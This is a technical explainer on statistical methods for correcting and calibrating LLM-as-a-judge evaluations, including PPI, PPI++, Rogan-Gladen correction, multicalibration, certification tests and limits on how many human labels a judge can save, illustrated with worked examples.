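Poor discrimination matters most when a judge has to choose among answers to the same question. Landesberg had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 questions from Chatbot Arena. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same question. Picking the top-scoring answer achieved just 21% of the possible improvement over a random choice. Much of the overall correlation came from recognising which questions tend to get good answers. A judge that gave every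 answer its question's average quality could have calibrated scores and still be useless for choosing between those answers.

### Opposite errors in two groups

Suppose a judge gives 1,000 answers an 80% chance of being good, and 800 of them are. Half are short and half are long.

| | Answers | Stated chance | Good answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 500 | 80% | 450 (90%) |
| Long | 500 | 80% | 350 (70%) |
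| All | 1,000 | 80% | 800 (80%) |

The judge is calibrated overall, but it overestimates the pass rate of long answers by 10 points and underestimates that of short answers by 10 points. If 80% of model A's answers are long and only 20% of model B's are, their true pass rates are 74% and 86%, yet the judge gives both models 80%.

*Multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires calibration within every group on a list, at every level of confidence. The groups can overlap, so the same answer may be long, in Welsh and the first of a pair. A typical algorithm finds a group and a band of confidence where the average error is too large, shifts the probabilities there, and repeats. Each correction lowers the squared error, so the algorithm eventually stops. In the example, it would move short answers to 90% and long ones to 70%. Unlike temperature scaling, this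 changes the order of the answers, so it can also improve discrimination.

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies this to comparisons between two answers. Its algorithm takes the judge's stated confidence and a numerical summary of how the answers differ, and searches for groups by itself. On five datasets, with Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B as the judge, it reduced the worst group error by a median of 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for answers from the judge's own model family. Accuracy rose by 4.6 points on average. Telling the algorithm which groups to protect reduced the errors further.

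These gains require many labels. On a dataset with 73,900 comparisons, four-fifths of them used for training, the worst error for position fell to 2.8%. On MT-Bench, with 709 comparisons, it was still 13.4%, although some of that is measurement noise. The paper's guarantee also weakens as a group gets rarer. If 5% of the chatbot's answers are in Welsh and a fifth of those fall in a given band of confidence, only one answer in 100 helps to correct that band for Welsh answers. Measuring a rate near 80% to within 5 points takes about 250 labels, so the doctors would have to grade 25,000 randomly chosen answers or seek out Welsh ones. A bias may also remain if the algorithm can't detect it from its inputs and nobody has put it on the list.

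### Calibration and conformal coverage

Conformal sets can have the guaranteed coverage even if the judge is badly calibrated, because the method depends only on the ranking of the judge's errors. For a pass-or-fail judge, temperature scaling can remove most of the calibration error without changing any of the conformal sets.

Calibration doesn't guarantee coverage either. Suppose that whenever a judge gives a rating of 4 with 60% confidence, the doctors also give a 4 in 60% of cases. The judge's confidence is calibrated, but the doctors could give any other rating in the remaining 40%. If they give all of those answers a 1, the interval from 3 to 5 contains their rating only 60% of the time. Calibrating the probability of every possible rating would solve this, but it takes more labels. Temperature scaling also lacks the finite-sample guarantee of conformal prediction, so a company has to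 check the adjusted probabilities on labels it has held back.

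## How can a few human labels correct a judge's average score?

A company can estimate its chatbot's true pass rate even if the judge is unreliable on individual answers, as long as it knows how far the judge's mistakes shift the average. It can estimate that shift from a few hundred human labels. Several methods make this correction using the same data, but they differ in precision and in what they assume about the judge.

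Suppose the example judge passes 72% of 10,000 answers. The doctors then label another 200 answers, drawn at random from the same source, and the judge grades those too.

| | Judge passes | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors say good | 126 | 14 | 140 |
| Doctors say bad | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Total | 144 | 56 | 200 |

For simplicity, this sample mirrors the 10,000 answers exactly. The judge's sensitivity is 126/140 = 0.9, its specificity is 42/60 = 0.7, and it passes 72% of the sample. Every method below therefore gives the same corrected pass rate, 70%, and only the margin of error differs. The doctors' 200 labels alone also give 70%, with a 95% margin of 6.4 points, so a correction is worthwhile only if its margin is smaller.

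### Subtracting the judge's average error

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced under that name in 2023, measures the judge's average error on the calibration set and subtracts it from the raw score:

PPI estimate = judge's pass rate on the target data − (judge's pass rate − doctors' pass rate, both on the calibration set)

In the example, this is 72% − (72% − 70%) = 70%. If the labelled answers are a random sample of the target data, the estimate is unbiased at any sample size, however bad the judge is. The judge's quality affects only the variance:

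variance = p(1 − p)/n + (variance of the difference between verdict and label)/m

Here p is the raw pass rate, n is the number of answers that only the judge has graded, and m is the number of human labels. With 10,000 verdicts, the first term is tiny. The second depends mostly on how often the judge and the doctors disagree, which is 32 times in 200. The margin comes to 5.6 points.

The method is older than its current name, and *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that survey statisticians know it as the difference estimator. It also works unchanged for ratings, because the company can subtract an average error in points just as easily.

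### Solving for the true rate

The *Rogan-Gladen correction* dates from 1978, when Rogan and Gladen used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It takes the formula for the expected raw pass rate and solves it for the true rate:

true rate = (raw pass rate + specificity − 1) / J

This gives (0.72 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 70%. Lee and colleagues recommend this estimator for AI judges, with the following variance:

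variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J²

θ is the estimated true rate, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good answers in the calibration set. The first term reflects the limited number of verdicts, and the other two reflect uncertainty about the judge's error rates. The margin is 8.3 points. About 97% of the variance comes from the calibration set, so even an unlimited number of verdicts would reduce the margin only to 8.2 points. Once Lee and colleagues' small-sample adjustments are in place, the interval runs from 61.4% to 78.4%.

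Dividing by J makes the correction sensitive to errors in the numerator. A J of 0.6 multiplies them by about 1.7, and a J of 0.2 would multiply them by five.

Lee and colleagues try to narrow the interval by choosing how many good and bad answers to label. Their rule would assign about 120 of the 200 labels to good answers and 80 to bad ones, which lowers the margin only from 8.3 points to 8.2. The rule is also awkward to follow, because nobody knows whether an answer is good until a doctor has graded it.

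The correction gets harder with more than two grades, because the company must estimate how often the judge confuses each grade with every other. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 papers with six possible review scores, using 200 labelled papers to estimate the judge's errors. The correction worked well for "accept", raising the judge's count from 157 to 195 when the true count was 200. It helped little for "weak reject", lowering the judge's count from 322 to 280 when the true count was 300.

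### How much weight the judge deserves

PPI can give the judge's verdicts too much weight. Suppose the doctors' random sample happens to contain 150 good answers instead of 140. The judge, with the same error rates as before, passes 75% of the sample but only 72% of the target data, which suggests that the sample is better than average. Plain PPI moves the doctors' 75% down by the full three points, to 72%. *PPI++*, a tuned version of the method, moves it by only part of the difference:

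PPI++ estimate = doctors' pass rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on the target data − judge's pass rate on the calibration set)

With λ = 0 the company ignores the judge, and with λ = 1 it gets plain PPI. The value with the lowest variance is:

λ = covariance of verdict and label / [variance of the verdict × (1 + m/n)]

For the unlucky sample, λ is 0.59 and the estimate is 73.2%. For the original sample, λ is 0.61 and the margin falls to 5.1 points, about the same as 316 labels from the doctors would give on their own.

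In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) ask how small an estimator's variance can be. An estimator's *influence function* describes how much each observation moves the estimate. Among the influence functions that suit a given problem, the *efficient* one has the smallest variance in large samples, and an estimator built on it can't be improved without further assumptions.

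For pass-or-fail verdicts, the resulting estimator is simple. In the original sample, 126 of the 144 answers the judge passed are good (87.5%), as are 14 of the 56 it rejected (25%). The company applies these shares to the target data:

0.72 × 87.5% + 0.28 × 25% = 70%

Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples this is equivalent to PPI++ with the best λ. It is also equivalent to *maximum likelihood*, which finds the pass rate and judge error rates that make the observed counts most probable. All three have a margin of 5.1 points here.

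The equivalence with PPI++ may not hold for ratings. If the doctors' average score rises unevenly as the judge's rating goes from 1 to 5, a single multiplier can't describe the relationship. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, all the corrected intervals kept their coverage, but the narrowest came from methods that could fit the uneven relationship, for instance by learning a separate average for each rating.

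The table adds a weaker judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.6.

| Method | 95% margin, example judge (J = 0.6) | 95% margin, weaker judge (J = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 6.4 points | 6.4 points |
| PPI | 5.6 | 7.1 |
| PPI++ or influence function | 5.1 | 5.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 8.3 | 15.0 |

In large samples, PPI++ is equivalent to a weighted average of the human-only estimate and the Rogan-Gladen estimate. The human-only estimate depends on how many good answers are in the sample, while the Rogan-Gladen estimate depends on how often the judge errs on each kind of answer, so their errors are unrelated. With the example judge, the best weights are 63% and 37%, respectively. Using Rogan-Gladen alone discards the information in the doctors' own pass rate.

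### When a correction is worse than ignoring the judge

With the weaker judge, plain PPI has a larger margin of error than the doctors' labels alone. PPI removes the judge's bias but adds random variation from the judge's mistakes, which can outweigh the benefit of the extra verdicts. With many verdicts, this happens whenever the best λ is below about one half.

Even with unlimited verdicts, Rogan-Gladen beats human labels alone only if the correlation between verdict and label is above about 0.71. The example judge's correlation is only 0.61. Lee and colleagues checked seven judges on Chatbot Arena comparisons involving the model Alpaca 13B, and none was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 was among those closer to the boundary. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier task.

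PPI++ can still have this problem, even though it can set λ to zero, because the company has to estimate λ from the same scarce labels. Mani and colleagues show that, for data that follow a bell curve, PPI++ beats human labels alone only if the correlation between verdict and label exceeds 1/√(m − 2), where m is the number of labels. That threshold is 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.07 with 200. The example judge easily exceeds it, but a poor judge in a small study may not.

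Using the same labels to tune λ and to estimate the pass rate also biases the estimate slightly and tends to make its interval too narrow. *Cross-fitting* addresses both problems. The company tunes λ on one half of the labels and estimates the pass rate on the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. Each λ is then tuned on half as many labels, which raises the required correlation at 20 labels to 0.35.

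Chen and colleagues tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena that compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models, with 414 to 494 votes per comparison. They used a random tenth of the votes as the calibration set. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, were poor, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals for the win rate were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with plain PPI and 76 to 96 with Rogan-Gladen.

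Their comparison leaves out the simplest alternative, using the human votes alone. With 41 to 49 votes, a standard 90% interval would be about 23 to 26 points wide, narrower than any of the corrected ones, so these judges seem to have added no precision. Large-sample theory implies that PPI++ intervals should be at least as narrow as the standard ones, so the extra width must come from the small calibration sets or the way the intervals handle them.

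### What has to stay the same

Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen despite its wider intervals, because it can still work when the mix of good and bad answers changes. Chen and colleagues prefer PPI++ and the influence-function estimator because these methods are more precise. The two groups disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about the calibration set.

Rogan-Gladen assumes that the probability of a verdict given the truth, P(pass | good) and P(pass | bad), is the same in the calibration set and the target data. The influence-function estimator and PPI++ assume the same about the reverse probabilities, P(good | pass) and P(good | reject). Plain PPI assumes that the average difference between verdict and label is the same in both sets. A random sample of the target data satisfies all these conditions, but other calibration sets may satisfy only one.

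The table shows two such sets. In both cases, the true pass rate on the target data is 70% and the judge passes 72%. The first set is an old collection of 100 good and 100 bad answers, on which the judge has its usual error rates. For the second set, the company asked the doctors to label 80 answers that the judge had passed and 80 that it had rejected.

| Method | Old set, half good | Set chosen by verdict |
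|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 50% | 56% |
| PPI | 62% | 78% |
| PPI++ | 57% | 70% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 70% | 91% |

In the old set, only 75% of the answers the judge passed are good, compared with 87.5% in the target data, so the PPI++ estimate is biased. The Rogan-Gladen estimate is biased in the set chosen by verdict, because the judge appears to have a sensitivity of 0.78 and a specificity of 0.86 there.

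Lee and colleagues ran a simulation like the first case. They fixed the judge's error rates and a true pass rate of 50%, and varied the calibration set's pass rate from 25% to 75%. Only Rogan-Gladen remained unbiased. They describe the other methods as requiring the same share of good answers in both datasets. That follows if the judge's error rates are fixed, but not in general, since PPI++ succeeds in the second case with shares of 56% and 70%.

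A judge's error rates may differ between the two datasets because its accuracy depends partly on the answers it grades, as Fiedler's results for Mistral Large showed. If a new chatbot's mistakes are more plausible and the judge's specificity falls from 0.7 to 0.5, a true pass rate of 70% produces a raw rate of 78%, and correcting that with the old error rates gives 80%. Lee and colleagues argue that fixed error rates are realistic because evaluators normally use the same judge and instructions for both datasets, but they acknowledge that differences in length, style or type of prompt could change the rates. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) also assumes fixed error rates when it compares two models, and states that this assumption holds only if the judge is equally accurate on both.

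The opposite assumption can fail too. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) used one model's answers to learn how a judge's scores relate to reference labels, which came from GPT-5 instead of people. The relationship held for three other versions of the model, but it greatly overestimated the quality of a fourth, which they had deliberately made unhelpful.

Chen and colleagues assume a random calibration set and leave changes in the data to future work, so their results don't contradict those of Lee and colleagues. A company with 200 fresh labels from the target data has no reason to accept Rogan-Gladen's wider interval. If it has only old labels, it has to decide which relationship is more likely to still hold, and the interval won't reflect the risk that it chose wrongly.

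### Certifying that a model meets a standard

A company may need to decide whether a chatbot meets a standard, rather than estimate its failure rate. In the example, 30% of the chatbot's answers are bad. Suppose the standard requires a failure rate below 35%, with at most a 5% chance of certifying a model that doesn't meet it. Feng and colleagues' test is closely related to the Rogan-Gladen correction, but it adjusts the 35% limit instead of the judge's score.

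The first step is to find how many answers the judge would reject if the true failure rate were exactly 35%:

shifted limit = (1 − sensitivity) + J × 35% = 10% + 0.6 × 35% = 31%

The company can't certify every model whose rejection rate is below 31%, because both the rejection rate and the shifted limit are uncertain. Feng and colleagues therefore lower the threshold by 1.645 standard errors, using this variance:

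variance = L(1 − L)/n + α² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + (1 − α)² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁

L is the shifted limit and α is the original one. The three terms are 0.00002, 0.00043 and 0.00027, so nearly all the uncertainty again comes from the calibration set. The judge rejects 28% of answers, which is above the 26.6% threshold, so the chatbot fails even though it meets the standard.

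The table compares this test with three alternatives. The last column gives each test's approximate *power*, the chance that it would certify a model with a true failure rate of 30%.

| Test | Observed rate | Must be below | Certified? | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues' test | 28.0% | 26.6% | No | 30% |
| Same test, judge's error rates known exactly | 28.0% | 30.2% | Yes | Nearly 100% |
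| Human labels alone | 30.0% | 29.5% | No | 43% |
| PPI++ | 30.0% | 30.8% | Yes | 62% |

Feng and colleagues call the loss from having to estimate the judge's error rates the "oracle gap". In this example, the gap is so large that the company would do better to use the doctors' labels alone. They derive the condition under which their test beats human labels alone, and the example judge doesn't meet it. In their experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe answers, their test beat human labels when the judge was good enough, but PPI-based tests typically had even more power. They accept the lower power because their method gives the judge's two error rates separately, which helps a developer choose a better judge. The developer should make that choice using data other than the calibration set.

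The proof that the risk of false certification is close to 5% uses the Berry-Esseen theorem, which limits how far the distribution of an average can be from a bell curve. The possible error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels. For 60 bad answers, 1/√n is about 0.13, and the proof multiplies this by a constant that Feng and colleagues don't specify, so the theorem alone can't show that the risk is close to 5%. Their experiments are better evidence, because the test kept to the 5% level in them.

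The approximation is weakest when the calibration set contains few bad answers. If there are ten and the judge rejects them all, the estimated specificity is 1 and its variance term is zero, so the test is calculated as if the judge were certain to catch every bad answer. A judge with a true specificity of 0.8 would still reject all ten 11% of the time. Feng and colleagues suggest exact binomial bounds as a future remedy.

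The 5% is also an average over calibration sets. With 10,000 verdicts, the rejection rate hardly varies between batches of answers, so with an unlucky calibration set, the company could certify the same substandard model almost every time it repeated the test with those labels.

### Putting bounds on the judge's errors

The oracle gap suggests that outside knowledge about the judge would be valuable. If the company knew both error rates exactly, the margin in the example would shrink from 5.1 points to about 1.4. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) try to capture some of this gain in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. They use maximum likelihood but restrict the judge's error rates to set ranges.

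Wrong bounds cause a bias that more verdicts can't remove. Suppose the company fixed the share of good answers that the judge rejects at 15%, when it is really 10%. The estimated failure rate would be about 24% instead of 30%. If the company made an equal mistake about the share of bad answers the judge catches, fixing it at 75% when it is really 70%, the estimate would be about 28%. Shen and colleagues prove that when failures are rare, as they usually are in a safety test, mistakes about how the judge treats good answers matter more than mistakes about how it treats bad ones.

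In practice, they take the bounds from the calibration set. They start by assuming that every error rate is equally likely, update this with the labels, and keep the central 75% of the resulting distribution. In the example, this gives a range of about 63% to 76% for the share of bad answers the judge catches, and 8% to 14% for the share of good answers it rejects. The ranges are wider when there are fewer labels.

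These bounds add no information about the judge, because the likelihood already includes the same labels. Any gain has to come from ruling out extreme estimates, so it should be largest when labels are scarce, as Shen and colleagues found. On toxic comments and unsafe answers, the bounds reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, which makes a typical error about 5% smaller. A version that groups answers by the judge's confidence and estimates error rates separately for each group reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30%.

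Their theorems cover only error rates fixed at single values, not ranges estimated from the same labels. A lower mean squared error also doesn't guarantee an interval's coverage, particularly when the estimator has some bias. The method looks more promising for a company that already has reliable bounds on the judge's error rates from another source, such as a large earlier study of the same judge on similar answers.

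### Rankings

PPI can also correct scores that combine several verdicts. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) applies it to Precision@4, the share of relevant items among a search engine's top four results. People label individual results, but the score is computed for the whole query. Divekar therefore has the judge output a probability that each result is relevant, and uses these probabilities to compute the expected score over the 16 possible patterns of relevant and irrelevant results. This calculation assumes that one result's relevance doesn't depend on another's.

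Adding 60,000 queries judged by Claude 3 Sonnet to 30 human-labelled queries reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50. Adding only 3,000 judged queries reduced it almost as much, because the 30 labels had become the limiting factor. Divekar also used 100 human labels and 8,400 judgments to rank three versions of a working search system, and a later trial with real users confirmed the order. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because a random order would match one time in six.

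Corrected scores can still be too uncertain to rank models in a single order. *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (2024) uses PPI to give each model a *rank-set*, the set of positions it could plausibly hold. Suppose three models have corrected pass rates of 82%, 79% and 70%, each with a margin of 3 points. The first two intervals overlap, so both models get the rank-set "first or second", while the last model is clearly third.

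If the company wants all the rank-sets to be right together 95% of the time, it can apply a Bonferroni correction. With three models, this means giving each interval a coverage of about 98.3%. The margins grow with the number of models, so a long leaderboard needs many more labels than a single comparison.

### When there are too few labels for a bell curve

All the margins in this section rely on the normal approximation, which can break down with very few labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) finds that its large-sample formulas match simulations well, but differ noticeably below 20 labels. Bowyer and colleagues give a much more cautious threshold of a few hundred items.

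Suppose the doctors label only 20 answers, 14 good and 6 bad, and agree with the judge on every one. Plain PPI then estimates that the judge makes no errors, with zero variance in that estimate. Its interval runs from 71.1% to 72.9%, as narrow as if the company had 10,000 human labels. But a judge that agrees with people 95% of the time would match all 20 labels in 36% of samples. If its mistakes were all false passes, the true pass rate would be 67%.

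Rogan-Gladen fails in a different way. Suppose the judge passes 13 of the 14 good answers but rejects only 2 of the 6 bad ones. The estimated J is then 0.26, and the corrected pass rate is 20%, although the true rate is 70%. The example judge would reject two or fewer of six bad answers about 7% of the time. In simulations by Chen and colleagues with about 20 labels, Rogan-Gladen was noticeably biased, while the other corrections were not.

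*Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (Hofer, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that still accounts for uncertainty when a sample happens to contain no judge errors. For a pass-or-fail judge, the method treats three proportions as unknown: the share of good answers among those the judge passes, the share among those it rejects, and the judge's overall pass rate. A computer draws 10,000 plausible values for each, combines them into 10,000 possible true pass rates and keeps the middle 95%. When the doctors and the judge agree on all 20 answers, the resulting interval is roughly 17 points wide instead of 2.

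The improvement comes from modelling the proportions directly, not from the Bayesian approach alone. Hofer and colleagues found that a Bayesian version of plain PPI gave virtually the same intervals as the ordinary one. When the proportions are modelled directly, 14 good answers out of 14 still allow for the possibility of a few bad ones among the thousands that no doctor has read.

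## How much human labelling can a judge save?

With the example judge and PPI++, the doctors' 200 labels were as informative as 316 labels without a judge. Even an unlimited number of verdicts from the judge would raise the 316 only to 320. Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased method can beat this limit. They also proved that a judge that makes mistakes at least as often as the model it evaluates can at most double the value of the labels.

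### The limit for any judge

The limit depends only on ρ (rho), the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels:

largest possible factor = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

For the example judge, ρ² is 0.375 and the factor is 1.6. ρ² is also the share of labels saved, so the company could get the precision of 200 labels from 125.

This is because a verdict only partly predicts the label. With unlimited verdicts, the company would know exactly how many answers the judge passes, but would still need the doctors to find out how many of those are good. When 70% of answers are good, the variance of a label is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Among the answers the judge passes, 87.5% are good, which leaves a variance of 0.109. Among those it rejects, 25% are good, which leaves 0.188. The average remaining variance is 0.131, or 62.5% of the original, so the factor is 1/0.625 = 1.6.

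Dorner and colleagues rule out a better method using the Cramér-Rao bound, a general lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimators. They treat the true pass rate, the sensitivity and the specificity as three unknowns and calculate how much information each label and verdict provides about them. The resulting bound equals the variance of PPI++ with the best λ.

The proof assumes pass-or-fail verdicts, randomly chosen answers for labelling, and no prior knowledge of the judge's error rates. It also assumes the estimator ignores the content of the questions and answers. Dropping any of these assumptions may allow larger savings.

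The company can use the formula to plan how many labels to collect. Estimating a pass rate near 70% to within 5 points takes about 323 labels without a judge and 202 with the example judge. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) develops a framework for such calculations, but argues that expert ratings should remain the standard in areas such as safety and mental health.

### Why the factor is often at most two

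The factor-two limit applies when the judge's agreement rate with people is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's true pass rate, b. The original proof takes several pages of algebra, but a shorter argument gives the same result.

1. Take all the answers that received the same verdict, and let e be the share for which it is wrong. The variance of their labels is e(1 − e).
2. If the verdict is right at least half the time, 1 − e is at least ½, so the variance is at least e/2.
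3. Averaged over both verdicts, the remaining variance is at least half the judge's overall error rate.
4. If the judge errs at least as often as the model, its error rate is at least 1 − b, so the remaining variance is at least (1 − b)/2.
5. The original variance is b(1 − b), so at least 1/(2b) of it remains.

The factor is therefore at most 2b, which is never more than 2. (A similar argument covers judges that are usually wrong when they give one of the two verdicts.)

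The table compares the example judge with a much stronger one, whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.95.

| Judge | Chatbot's true pass rate | Agreement with people | ρ² | Largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example judge | 70% | 84% | 0.38 | 1.6 |
| Example judge | 90% | 88% | 0.24 | 1.3 |
| Stronger judge | 70% | 95% | 0.78 | 4.6 |
| Stronger judge | 95% | 95% | 0.45 | 1.8 |

Both judges save less human labelling on a better chatbot, even though their error rates stay the same. This matters for safety tests, where failures are usually rare. If 2% of a chatbot's answers are unsafe, the limit applies to every judge that agrees with people on at most 98% of answers.

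A judge saves very little human labelling in the case where it reverses a ranking, when questions have two options and the model gets right everything the judge does. Dorner and colleagues show that using the judge then multiplies the effective number of human labels by at most 1.125. If the judge is 80% accurate and the model 85%, 200 human labels with the judge are as informative as about 202 without it.

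### High agreement and no bias, but no savings

A judge can agree with people on most answers and give the right score on average, yet save no human labels. Suppose 95% of a chatbot's answers are good, and a judge passes a random 95% of answers without reading them. It agrees with people on 90.5% of answers, and its expected raw score is correct. But its verdicts are uncorrelated with the human labels, so the factor is 1.

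The judge's score is unbiased, but the company doesn't know that, so it can't simply use the score. It has to measure the bias using the doctors' labels, and with this judge, that takes as many labels as measuring the pass rate directly.

Youden's J is a better guide to the savings than agreement is. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for a judge with a J of at least zero, ρ² lies between 4b(1 − b)J² and J. In their data, the savings were usually close to the lower end of this range.

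### What the experiments found

Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible factor for several real judges. On MMLU, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B judged other models by using their own answers as the answer key. The factor exceeded two only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. It was often well below two, and it stayed below two even when GPT-4 judged Llama 3 70B. On MT-Bench, the factor for GPT-4 came close to two for some of the six models it judged, but never exceeded it.

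Graded scores helped somewhat. Dorner and colleagues used the probability that Llama 3.1 405B assigned to the evaluated model's answer, instead of checking whether the two models gave the same answer. This raised the factor in every case, to slightly above two for Llama 3 70B, but it remained below two for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their theorem for graded scores is also narrower, covering only PPI rather than every unbiased estimator.

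These models date from 2024 or earlier. Today's judges would do far better on MMLU, but so would the models they evaluate, and the limit depends on how a judge compares with the model it evaluates.

Newer judges have not saved much labelling of human preferences. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68.3% of comparisons between chatbots. If the two sides win equally often and the judge errs equally often in each direction, this agreement would reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of about 1.16. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) used recent Mistral and Qwen models as judges on three preference datasets. Correcting the judges' scores reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of 1.06 to 1.62.

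These results reflect how hard human preferences are to predict. For evenly matched models, cutting the number of human labels by more than a factor of two would require a judge to agree with people about 85% of the time, while people in the MT-Bench study agreed with each other only slightly more than 80% of the time. The factor-two theorem doesn't explain the results, because a model that wins half its comparisons has a "pass rate" of 50%, and almost any judge agrees with people more often than that.

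### Comparing two models

When two models answer the same questions, the number of labels a judge saves in comparing them depends on the correlation between the difference in their human scores and the difference in their judge scores. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that the share of labels saved is the square of this correlation. A judge whose scores mainly reflect how hard the questions are may therefore save many labels when it scores one model but few when it compares two.

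They tested this on six datasets of machine translations. For GEMBA, a judge built on a language model, the uncorrected intervals contained the true difference between two systems only about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human labels alone. Using different texts for the two systems raised the variance of the corrected estimate by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the dataset, so using the same texts is usually better. In simulations with few labels, however, the standard significance test gave too many false positives.

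Dorner and colleagues point out that the company should also tune λ for each comparison separately. But then a model gets a slightly different score in each comparison, so the results may not form a consistent ranking.

### Judges that make fewer mistakes than the model

Checking an answer can be easier than producing it, for example when the judge has a reference answer or a developer has trained it for one task. If the judge's error rate is a fraction ε of the model's, the limit becomes:

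largest possible factor ≤ 2/ε

A judge that makes half as many errors as the model could reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of up to four, and one that makes a tenth as many could reduce it by a factor of up to 20. Real savings may be much lower. For the chatbot with a 70% pass rate, the stronger judge in the table makes a sixth as many errors as the chatbot, so the limit is a factor of 12, but the actual factor is only 4.6.

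By the same reasoning, a judge should save more labels when it evaluates weak models. A company comparing cheap models for a simple task may save far more labels than a laboratory testing its newest model.

### Choosing which answers to label

The company can also use the judge's verdicts to choose which answers the doctors read. In *stratified sampling*, it divides the answers into groups, or strata, takes a random sample from each, and weights the results by the groups' sizes. In the example, the doctors would label 144 answers that the judge passed and 56 that it rejected, in proportion to the size of each group. The factor is again 1.6, and the company doesn't need a correction formula.

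Liu and colleagues tested this by sorting answers into ten bins by judge score and labelling a quarter of each dataset. Compared with sampling that ignored the scores, this reduced the labelling needed by a factor of 1.07 to 1.62 on preference data. The factor reached 2.96 on AttributedQA, where the task is to answer questions and cite evidence. The savings were probably larger there because the judge only has to check whether the evidence supports the answer.

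Once Liu and colleagues had stratified the sample, even the best possible linear correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%. Stratification and correction use the same information, so a company can't add their savings together. In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) combined the two and found that 300 labels were about as informative as 600 on a set of multilingual summaries. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that stratification alone might have achieved much of this gain.

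**Unequal sampling.** The doctors can save more labelling by concentrating on the groups where their labels vary most. The best number of labels for each group is proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of its labels. For the example judge, this means labelling 133 passed answers and 67 rejected ones, which raises the factor only from 1.60 to 1.63.

The gain is much larger for the stronger judge and the chatbot with a 95% pass rate. The judge rejects 9.5% of answers, and half of those are good, compared with 99.7% of the answers it passes. The best plan is to split the labels equally between the two groups, which raises the factor from 1.8 to 5.3. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes the company picks answers to label at random.

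Dorner and colleagues found that stratification rarely reduced the human labelling needed by more than a factor of two, but their test doesn't rule out larger reductions. They grouped questions by the 57 MMLU subjects rather than by the judge's verdicts, and measured only how much the judge added within each subject.

The 5.3 figure is hard to rely on in practice. If the doctors label 100 of the passed answers, there is a 76% chance that they find no bad ones, and in that case the usual interval would be too narrow. The company also has to guess in advance how much each group varies.

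An overconfident judge makes that guess unreliable. When Liu and colleagues used the judge's probabilities to allocate labels on AttributedQA, the effect on mean squared error ranged from a 50% reduction to a 72% increase, depending on the system. In the worst case, the judge was almost certain about the answers in its top bin, so the rule gave that bin five labels instead of 25, but only 77% of the bin's answers were supported by their evidence.

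They also tried labelling a small pilot sample first to see where people's labels varied. A cautious version of this reduced the error for 17 of the 19 systems, but its 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling, which seems sensible for a company without good evidence about where the judge fails.

### Choosing items one at a time

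*Active* methods also use the results so far to select the next item. In *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) estimate a new model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions. They use older models' results to predict which questions the new one will get right, and mostly ask those whose outcome is uncertain. To avoid bias, they give more weight to results on questions that were less likely to be selected.

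They report that, given complete results from 2,200 older models, their method matched uniform sampling with a fifth to a quarter of the questions, and its 95% intervals had close to 95% coverage. It was 1.8 to 2.4 times as efficient as the best alternative. Without earlier results on the benchmark, its gain over uniform sampling was at most a factor of 1.32.

The comparison with uniform sampling may overstate the method's advantage. The paper's uniform sampling estimate divides the number of correct answers by the planned number of questions, although the actual number varies by chance. For a model with 40% accuracy, this makes the variance about 1.7 times that of an ordinary average.

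Dorner and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this method, which uses no judge, draws on information about individual questions and doesn't sample them at random. The method's guarantee holds only for large samples and for accuracy on that set of questions. The method can save human labels if experts have to grade each answer, but it is of little use for a new chatbot task with no earlier results.

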